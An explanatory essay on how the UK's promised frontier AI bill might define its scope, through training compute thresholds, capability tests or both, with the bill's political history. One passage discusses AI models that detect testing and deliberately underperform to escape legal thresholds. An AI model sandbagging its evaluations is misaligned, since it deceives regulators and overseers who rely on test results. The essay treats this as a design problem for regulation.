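# Compute criteria in the United Kingdom's planned frontier AI legislation

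## Training compute and the frontier AI bill the UK has promised

The United Kingdom's Labour government has promised a frontier AI bill since 2024. The bill would place binding duties on the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. As of early December 2026 the government has not published it, so there is no official British figure for how much computing power a developer must use before the law applies. The numbers some commentators attach to the bill, such as 10^26 FLOP, are guesses. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

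Any such law must specify whom it covers. The best-known way to do this is by computing power, which foreign legislators have already used.

### What training compute measures

A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Large training runs take so many that people count them in powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much, so a training run at the higher figure takes far more money and electricity.

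Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A slow cluster that runs for a year can reach the same total as a fast one that runs for a month.

For the usual kind of language model, anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can estimate the total with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

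Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into, each typically a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

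For example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. The Llama run used almost four times the European figure and less than two-fifths of the Californian one. To reach 10^26 with the same amount of text, Meta would have needed a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters. Neither threshold has any force in British law.

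Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. For example, 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed, would together perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and take about 69 days to match the Llama run. Both methods work from plans as well as records. Compute appeals to legislators mainly because a developer that has chosen its model size and dataset, or booked its chips, knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use.

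The estimate leaves out some operations, in particular those that relate the tokens of a long text to one another. Many recent models also have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for any given token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. A developer that put in the full parameter count could overstate its compute several times over. A separate count is needed for later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. A law that sets a compute figure therefore also has to define which operations, parameters and rounds of training count toward it.

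### Why the law needs a scope test

Labour's promise concerns only a handful of AI developers, most of them abroad, although many organisations in Britain train models and far more build products on other people's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, and that these firms are outside the UK's jurisdiction. An Act would need a scope test that lets a developer, a regulator and ultimately a judge tell whether the duties apply to a particular company or model. It would also need to require some connection to Britain, such as the sale of the model there, since the training will usually have happened elsewhere.

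The phrase ministers have used, "the most powerful AI models", cannot on its own define which models the bill would cover, because it describes a ranking. A company cannot tell where its model ranks without knowing what to measure and what its competitors are about to release. The British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI has the same drawback, because it compares models with the best existing ones.

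Commentators on the bill offer several replacements. Parliament could set a compute threshold, so that duties begin once training compute passes a stated number. It could use capability benchmarking, in which testers measure what a model can do in chosen areas of risk, such as cyber attacks, and the results decide whether the rules apply. Ministers or a regulator could designate companies by name, without testing compute or capability. Or the state could monitor computing power by tracking chips and data centres, and so learn of large training runs regardless of who is planning them.

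These tests can be applied at different times. A developer can forecast its compute before training begins, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Designation gives listed companies complete certainty but doesn't cover a newcomer until someone adds it to the list. Monitoring could give the earliest warning, but only where the government can observe the data centres, and most of the relevant ones are outside Britain. A bill could combine two or more of these tests.

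### Acts, regulations and the AI Security Institute

A drafter must also choose where in the law to put the test. An Act of Parliament is primary legislation. Both Houses debate it and can amend it line by line, and changing it afterwards normally takes another Act. Secondary legislation consists of regulations that ministers make under powers given by an Act. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. Parliament could write a figure such as 10^26 into the Act itself, or let ministers set the figure in regulations.

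The choice matters because compute thresholds become outdated as training runs grow. If, for illustration, the largest runs grow fourfold every year, they grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the top few developers starts to cover many more. Labour has been in office for 29 months without publishing its bill. At the same assumed rate, the largest runs would have grown nearly thirtyfold in that time.

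Such a law would probably involve the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In a speech the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the institute had over a hundred technical staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, compares AISI's work to crash-testing a car before sale and reports that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models of the American developer Anthropic. AISI is not a regulator, and it sees unreleased models because their developers agree to show them. It can therefore work without a legal definition of frontier AI for now, but a definition becomes pressing once the law imposes obligations.

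### What Labour promised, and when

The promise dates from Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election, published that June. In the chapter on growth, *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour undertook to ensure the safe development and use of AI by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop "the most powerful AI models". This is still the firmest wording the party has used. It commits a Labour government to binding rules and indicates roughly how many companies they would cover.

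Labour won the election in July 2024. At the opening of Parliament on 17 July, King Charles read the King's Speech, which the government writes to set out the laws it intends to pass in the coming session. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) said the government would "seek to establish" suitable legislation on AI. The law would impose requirements on "those working to develop" AI models, and the speech again limited this to "the most powerful" ones.

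The changes from the manifesto are small, and they all loosen the commitment. "Introducing" became "seek to establish", and "binding regulation" became "requirements". The handful of companies became "those working to develop" the models, which could include a university or a start-up as well as a large laboratory. That phrase also suggests that the duties would apply during development and not only at release. The text gives the names of planned bills in square brackets, as it does for the Employment Rights Bill in the sentence just before the one on AI, but the sentence on AI has no bracket. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), counted more than 35 new bills and reported that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific law on AI.

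Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that summer, was more specific about the content. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a September 2025 opinion piece in PoliticsHome, quotes him as saying in 2024 that Labour would put the voluntary codes then governing frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and require frontier laboratories to release their safety data. These remarks don't specify which laboratories count as frontier ones.

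Lawyers first expected the bill in March 2025, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025). That month, the London law firm Lewis Silkin instead published an article titled *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). A separate AI bill, easily confused with the government's, reached the House of Lords on 4 March 2025. The UK Parliament's page on the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists it as a private member's bill, which means that an individual member introduced it, not the government.

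In June 2025 the Guardian reported a longer postponement, which Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* summarises. Kyle now wanted at least another year, and the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources expected in May 2026. Labour had started with a narrow bill focused on large language models, but Kyle now intended a broader one that would cover copyright as well as safety. Adding copyright would change the problem of scope, because a safety law for a handful of companies must define clearly which ones it covers, while copyright questions arise for anyone who trains a model on other people's work, at any scale.

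The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not include an AI bill. The contents list of the government's briefing, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), has 37 bills and draft bills, and the speech does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026) remarked on the absence of AI legislation, and SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI only in the plans for testing new products. Those plans are part of the Regulating for Growth Bill, which some websites wrongly call an AI safety framework. The bill concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are powers to relax existing rules temporarily so that companies can test products under supervision. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, judged the wording of the 2024 speech more tentative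 than the manifesto's, but pointed out that the government had repeatedly committed itself to some form of AI legislation.

Keir Starmer was still prime minister on that day in May. By Labour's autumn conference, Andy Burnham had replaced him and Narayan was in the cabinet. Burnham gave AI a higher profile but did not bring back the bill. He told the conference that he would put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and would follow that with a new global code. Narayan said at the conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan also argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called that an overstatement.

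In September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human abilities. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. On 12 October Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." This leaves legislation possible but gives no date or list of companies.

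On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he called for international agreement on four guardrails. Two of them look much like duties from a frontier AI bill: developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Burnham wants to secure the guardrails through a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. The only bill in the announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of services such as health, energy and water.

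Two days later Business Quarter, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), described the policy as common international standards first and dedicated British legislation afterwards. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). In interviews that weekend, he also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that the independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Such testing is the most obvious duty for a frontier AI law to impose, and the manifesto's wording would have made it binding.

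## The case for defining frontier AI by what models can do

British governments have defined frontier AI by what models can do, without reference to computing power. The wording dates from 2023 and early 2024, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. It exists in three versions, and the seemingly trivial differences between them would matter in an Act of Parliament.

### Three versions of the definition

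The first version of the capability-based definition appeared in October 2023 in *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". A companion paper by GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, called this "the government's chosen definition", although the discussion paper carried a disclaimer that it was not government policy.

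At the time, the definition mostly covered large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, but the government noted that frontier systems might one day use another technology. The discussion paper did not cover powerful narrow systems (those that do one kind of task very well), such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold. However, one of its diagrams included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities in the summit's scope, with bioengineering models as the example.

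The second version is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed at the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Declaration is a political statement with no legal force, and it defines the frontier in one long sentence.

That sentence begins with highly capable general-purpose models, "including foundation models", which are trained on vast amounts of data and which developers can adapt to many uses. It describes models that "could" perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas the October paper used "can". The diplomats probably meant nothing by the change. In a statute, however, "could" might cover a model that cannot do something dangerous when sold but could do it after a customer connected it to the right tools.

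The sentence then adds, between dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The Declaration doesn't explain what the AI has to be relevant to. The comparison with today's most advanced models follows the second dash, and the grammar leaves unclear whether it applies to the narrow systems too. If it does, a bioengineering model has to match the best models, presumably at biology, since it couldn't match them at anything else. If it doesn't, the definition covers any narrow system that could do harm, however mediocre, possibly including the software that steers a car.

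The Bletchley Declaration's comparison with "today's" models is tied to the time of signing and includes no measure of capability. The signatories did not need a measure because everyone at Bletchley Park knew roughly which companies they were talking about.

The third version is "highly capable general-purpose AI", the term used in the UK government's 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The test is the same as in October 2023, except that it now applies to "foundation models". The government moved narrow systems to a separate category, "highly capable narrow AI", and proposed duties only for developers of general-purpose systems. It reasoned that narrow systems more often fall under an existing regulator, while developers of general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". It left room to add narrow systems later.

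A drafter would have to revise this version before using it in legislation. The government defined a foundation model as one that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, but defined highly capable narrow AI as a foundation model that performs a narrow set of tasks, which is close to a contradiction. The government also repeated that future systems might use a different technology, but a definition that starts with "foundation models" could exclude those systems.

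### Why abilities are an attractive test

The case for defining frontier AI by what models can do starts from the harms the law is meant to prevent. A model helps someone attack a hospital's computers only if it can find a way into them, however much compute was used to train it. If Parliament is worried about certain abilities, the most direct approach is to regulate the models that have them.

A law that defined frontier AI by what models can do would also not need amending when developers changed how they build models. The October 2023 paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If that rate held, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute now would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A compute threshold would have to be lowered to keep covering models with that ability.

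Much of the improvement also comes after the main training run. Developers and users can raise a model's performance with better prompts, tools such as web browsers, and "scaffolds", which are programs that let a model plan and carry out long series of steps. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on specialised material. The UK government pointed out that these upgrades cost a tiny fraction of the original training, so a wide range of people can make them. They add little to the model's total compute, but retesting its abilities would reveal their effect.

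People worried about biology are most drawn to the argument that a capability test can cover a small but dangerous model. The UK government gave the example of a model designed for drug discovery that a malicious user uses to create harmful compounds. Such a model could be cheap to train and useless outside chemistry. Whether a British law would cover it depends on which definition Parliament chose. The Bletchley wording would arguably include it, but the definitions of October 2023 and February 2024 would not, because the model is not general-purpose.

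### How companies use capability thresholds without a law

Developers already apply capability tests to themselves. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

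The signatories adopted the British definition with small changes. Their version covers "models or systems" and drops the word "today's" from the comparison. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and governments could contribute to these thresholds "as appropriate". It would also explain how it had chosen the thresholds and publish the result in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

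Each company sets its own capability thresholds and decides whether its own model has crossed them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the companies' published safety frameworks, found such thresholds in nine of them.

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity ability is a good example because the company recently had to use it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the threshold. One is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before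 deployment. At Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level. It had only preliminary test results and expert opinion, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, but the capability threshold helped to change a leading developer's behaviour within days, on incomplete evidence.

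A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out what every frontier developer should do at each threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to do all of this alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

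This argument supports legislation more than it supports leaving the decision to companies, because a statute could bind competitors at the same time. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems, and it mentions national regulation as one way to do this.

Governments have also discussed setting the thresholds themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. Britain has not yet defined its own. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety and put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first. It argued that a government accountable to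 Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

### A developer asks its lawyer

Suppose Parliament copied the October 2023 definition into an Act whose duties begin when a developer starts work on a frontier model. A company in Leeds plans to start training a language model in January and release it in October, and asks its lawyer whether the Act applies.

The model will write, translate, program and answer questions, so it is clearly general-purpose. The phrase "today's most advanced models" is harder to apply. If "today" means the day the Act came into force, the threshold would stay fixed as the industry's models improved. In a few years the Act would cover quite ordinary models from companies that nobody intended to regulate.

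If "today" is the day of release, the bar depends on what competitors do between January and October. The company could build exactly the model it planned and still fall outside the Act because two American rivals released better ones in September. Its model would be just as capable of helping a criminal. The appeal of defining frontier AI by capability is that the definition follows the danger, but a comparison with the best models measures how a developer ranks against its competitors, and the third-best model can still be dangerous.

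The lawyer also needs to know which models to compare with. OpenAI was testing Astra in August 2026 before the public could use it. If unreleased models like Astra count, a company in Leeds can't make the comparison, because it has no way of finding out how good they are. It is also unclear what counts as a match. The planned model might program as well as the best in the world but be much worse at biology, and the definition has no method for weighing strengths against weaknesses.

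Even with all this settled, the lawyer would need to forecast what the model will be able to do. Developers use formulas called "scaling laws" to predict, from compute and data, how well a model will guess the next word of a text. Average scores across many tasks are also fairly predictable, but the specific abilities that concern safety lawmakers are hard to predict. The UK government wrote in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a model would gain from more compute and data, and that users often discovered them only after release.

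So in January the lawyer can only answer "possibly". The company can test partly trained versions of the model, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for assessments at various stages of development. These tests would give some warning before October, but they would not help the company decide in January whether to appoint a safety officer, tell a regulator or buy better security. A duty to do any of those things before training could not sensibly depend on the result of a later test. A capability test is much better suited to duties that begin at release.

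### Naming the tests in regulations

Supporters of capability tests can reasonably reply that most of these problems come from the comparison with other models, which Parliament could drop. Regulations could instead name tests and pass marks. A model that completed, say, half of a set list of hacking tasks would be in scope regardless of what other models could do. Ministers could replace the tests as they went out of date, and the company in Leeds would at least know which results would bring its model into scope.

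Some companies already take roughly this approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their safety policies, though most developers do not.

Defining frontier AI by capability is difficult because a model's test score depends on the wording of the questions, the tools the testers provide and the number of attempts they allow. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each hacking task on any one attempt, it will complete about a tenth of the tasks with one attempt at each, far below a pass mark of 50%. With ten independent attempts at each, it will complete about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) and pass. A real attacker can usually try again, so the higher figure may be closer to the true danger, but the regulations would have to specify how many attempts to allow.

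Luck also affects test scores. If a test has 50 independent tasks and a model's true success rate is 45%, the model will score 50% or more about 28% of the time. A longer test would reduce this error, but dangerous tasks that resemble real attacks are slow and expensive to build.

The effort put into a test is harder to regulate than the number of attempts. Google acknowledges that outsiders may work significantly harder to draw out a model's abilities than it does to assess the model's risks. It responds by testing conservatively and setting "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model before it reaches the level of real concern. Google wants to find out what its model can do, but a developer that would take on legal duties if its model passed has some reason not to test thoroughly. It could submit a low score from a half-hearted test without falsifying anything. Regulations could give the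 testing to someone independent, but that tester would need access to the model before release, and the skill and time to get the best out of it.

Publishing the tests creates another problem, because a model trained on the official questions may get a score that overstates its abilities. The UK government noted in 2023 that language models often do worse on a question when it is reworded so that it no longer resembles their training data. The regulator could protect the questions by keeping them secret, but that would take away some of the certainty that was the reason for naming a test.

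### How far the tests can be trusted

In 2023 the government described safety testing as "ad-hoc", with no established standards. Developers now have much more elaborate procedures, but there is still no agreed pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks, and every one got less than 25% for how well it defined the risks the company would tolerate. The thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that had no measurable meaning. The paper assessed the documents, not the quality of the tests, but a drafter would have to turn words like these into law.

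In its 2026 policy, Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic writes in its own 2026 policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. One of its thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model meets this threshold, and no existing test settles the question. If these companies cannot yet fully specify such tests, despite complete access to their models and strong incentives to understand them, it would be surprising if a government department could set a reliable pass mark today.

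A model may also recognise that it is being tested, but its capability score becomes misleading only if it also holds back. Anthropic plans for this possibility. In discussing AI systems that might carry out sabotage, it declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A misleadingly low score would be the worst kind of error for a legal trigger, since a model that deliberately underperformed would escape the rules.

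A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a properly controlled test, it has the ability to do so. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen the wrong prompt or given up too early. The UK government recognised this limit when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute was never meant to declare a system "safe" on the basis of its tests, because the available techniques might not justify doing so.

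A law could account for this by putting the burden of proof on developers. A company would have the extra duties unless it could show good evidence that its model was below the threshold, which is close to how OpenAI treated Astra. A court would find this rule easier to apply than a pass mark, because it could ask whether the company had tested competently and reached a reasonable conclusion.

The law would still have to specify who must test their models. A serious assessment of hacking or biological ability takes specialists and money, and requiring one for every general-purpose model would burden universities and start-ups whose models are far from dangerous. Parliament would need a cheap way to identify the models worth testing, preferably before they are trained. This is one reason the 2024 response proposed combining capability tests with training compute.

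## The case for combining a compute threshold with capability tests

A law could use training compute to decide which models need thorough testing, and use the test results to decide which developers take on serious duties. The UK government proposed something close to this in February 2024, in two short paragraphs and a few questions, but left most of the mechanism to be worked out later.

### A call to report large training runs

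The suggestion that Britain should regulate AI by compute is slightly older than the government's definition of frontier AI. In early 2023 an independent panel published the Future of Compute Review, which recommended public investment in computing power, including a national AI Research Resource to narrow the gap between universities and companies. In *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues objected that the panel had not considered how to make sure people used this computing power responsibly. The panel acknowledged in one short paragraph that compute-intensive AI posed new risks, but made no practical recommendations for dealing with them.

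The five signatories were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank; Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge; Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI; and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. According to GovAI's website, they were giving their own views, not the organisation's.

They argued that computing hardware is a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or talent, because it is centralised, easy to count and hard to duplicate. They also thought it was more important for the government to know about the largest training runs in advance because the abilities of the most advanced systems were difficult to predict. They wanted the government to explore requiring companies to report runs above "a certain (very high) threshold", and possibly, in future, to apply for a licence. They did not suggest a figure. A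 voluntary pilot with the more willing companies could come first.

Companies that rent out computing power would also have to check who their largest AI customers were, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. Whittlestone and colleagues expected this to affect only a handful of customers. Their other two ideas were about the national resource. Researchers who wanted a larger share of it would have to show responsible use or accept outside review, as GovAI had already suggested in its evidence to the panel. Academics would get access to private laboratories' models as well as to raw computing power.

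A threshold has to be more accurate if it triggers licensing than if it triggers only reporting. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer fills in an unnecessary form, whereas under a licensing rule it may have to wait months for permission to train. Compute is a crude measure, so it is much easier to defend for reporting than for licensing.

### What people told the government about compute

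In its white paper on AI regulation, published on 29 March 2023, the UK government said that specific rules for foundation models would be premature and might stifle innovation. However, in a case study on large language models, it suggested monitoring the compute used to train them, which it considered "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent. One option was a legal duty to report models over a certain size. The government cautioned that the measure might become less useful if AI development became more open-source, because knowing who had trained a powerful model would no longer reveal who had access to it.

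Question F2 of the white paper's public consultation asked whether "measuring compute provides a potential tool that could be considered" in the governance of foundation models. According to the UK government's summary, half of respondents felt that compute was an inadequate proxy for governance requirements, and many of them argued that a compute threshold would quickly become outdated. Nearly half "somewhat agreed" that measuring compute would be useful, and suggested using it alongside other measures to decide whether a model should follow certain requirements. A few pointed out that it would also help to track the environmental impact of AI.

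The government gave no exact counts for this question. It received 409 written responses, and 359 remained after it removed duplicates and blanks. Of these, 84 did not follow the consultation's questions, so the government left them out of its proportions. That leaves 275 responses, 209 from the online survey and 66 from emails, so "half" means half of at most 275 answers. The true number of answers is probably lower, because not everyone answered every question. The government also warned that the sample might not represent public opinion. For example, several respondents from the creative industries sent identical or very similar answers, mostly about copyright.

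People often remember the consultation as a rejection of compute, perhaps partly because of how the government laid out its response. The main text mentions only the half of respondents who found compute inadequate, while the nearly equal group who saw some use in it appears only in an annex. The two groups were also answering slightly different questions, since someone can believe both that compute is an inadequate basis for regulation and that the government should measure it.

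In two of the published submissions, a "yes" or "no" answer revealed little about the respondent's position. The University of Aberdeen (2023) answered "no", but called measuring compute "certainly useful" for checking the environmental credentials of foundation models. It preferred a library of adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Developers would test their products against these prompts before release and publish the results, and a central regulator would repeat the tests regularly.

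In *AI regulation*, Krook, Downer, Winter and colleagues (2023) answered "yes" for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a publicly funded research programme, and called measuring compute capacity "paramount". But most of their reasons concerned energy use and the advantage of companies and countries that can afford more computing power, rather than the detection of dangerous models. They also listed several obstacles, including the lack of standard metrics, the variety of hardware and the complexity of model designs. Their response offers little more support than Aberdeen's "no" for the idea that a compute figure could identify a risky model.

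CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) came closest to what the government eventually proposed. It recommended a voluntary pilot in which leading AI laboratories would share their evaluations of model capabilities and information about their compute use with the government. The pilot was meant to help officials design regulation later, so the think tank did not have to say how a legal test should combine the two kinds of information.

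### The two-proxy proposal of February 2024

In its consultation response, the UK government accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy for a foundation model's capabilities. It wanted to base the scope of any rules on capabilities "wherever possible". But it recognised that "controls might need to be in place before a model's capability is known", and thought "limited and careful use of proxies" might be necessary in those cases.

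The first thresholds could rest on capability forecasts that combined two proxies: the amount of compute used to train the model, and capability benchmarking in areas where high capability would mean high risk. The paper judged that this combination could predict AI capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being. The thresholds would be "dynamic", so that they could respond quickly to advances in AI, and there might need to be a range of them.

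Nobody can benchmark a model that doesn't exist yet, so it is unclear what the government meant. It may have meant that testers would measure existing models, work out how their scores rose with compute, and extrapolate to the next one. Or it may have meant that compute would decide who is covered before training and test results would decide afterwards. The second reading looks more workable, because the first relies on forecasting specific dangerous abilities, which the government had called unreliable a few months earlier.

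The United States previously had a "range of thresholds". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes that the figure for models based on DNA or RNA was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A British law could use a similar split to include small biological models, if Parliament decided to cover narrow systems at all.

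Developers above the thresholds might have to be open about their training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance or act against misuse and unfair bias. The government was also exploring model licences and permits to enter the market. It proposed a compound threshold and, in the same document, listed questions for further work, including "What would a compound threshold for intervention look like?" It also asked at what stage it could be necessary to pause a model's development.

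The government was not yet proposing to legislate. It expected every country to need AI laws eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured", but set conditions for acting. It would have to conclude that existing mitigations were no longer adequate and that it had found well-targeted measures to replace them. It would also have to doubt that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and find that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. It would need confidence that compulsory measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

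These conditions are hard to meet together. The condition on voluntary measures is the easiest to meet, since one important company breaking its promises might be enough. The last is much harder, because the government would need good evidence that a remedy worked before anyone had been required to try it. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson welcomed the recognition that the most advanced systems would need binding rules, but worried that the government was moving too slowly.

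The Conservative government promised a series of expert discussion papers on its questions, more talks with experts in the summer of 2024, and an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of that year. The consultation's web page, the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), lists no discussion papers, but its update log ends on 6 February 2024, the day the response came out, so this is weak evidence about what officials published elsewhere. The Conservatives lost office in July, before the update was due. Their proposal does not bind Labour, whose own promise does not include a threshold. In its response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Labour committed to expanding Britain's sovereign compute capacity at least twentyfold, but that is separate from using compute to decide whom a law covers.

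### How a compound threshold could work

The 2024 proposal contains the parts of a procedure but does not put them in order. Suppose an Act set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the company in Leeds planned a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Its training compute would be about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The company's lawyer could therefore say in January that the Act would apply, whereas under a capability definition the lawyer could only say that it might.

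The company would first notify the regulator of how much compute it planned to use, when and where training would start, and how it would protect the model from theft. It would not need permission, so training could begin on schedule. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a GovAI paper, argues that compute suits this purpose because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. A company that started below the threshold and then decided to train for longer would have to notify the regulator before crossing it. A company that stopped early would have lost only the time spent writing the notice.

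Testing would start while the model was still in training. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, known as checkpoints, and the rules could require tests of these at set points, for instance after a quarter and half of the planned compute, which here would be 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the half-trained model was already good at breaking into computers, the company might have to improve its security before continuing. This would be one answer to the government's question about when a pause might be necessary, although the law would still have to specify who could order it.

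A full test would follow before release, with the tools and extra training that a determined user might add. The results would determine whether the company had to take on the expensive duties, such as independent checks of its safeguards. If the model fell well short of the dangerous level, the company could release it but would have to keep its records and test the model again after major upgrades.

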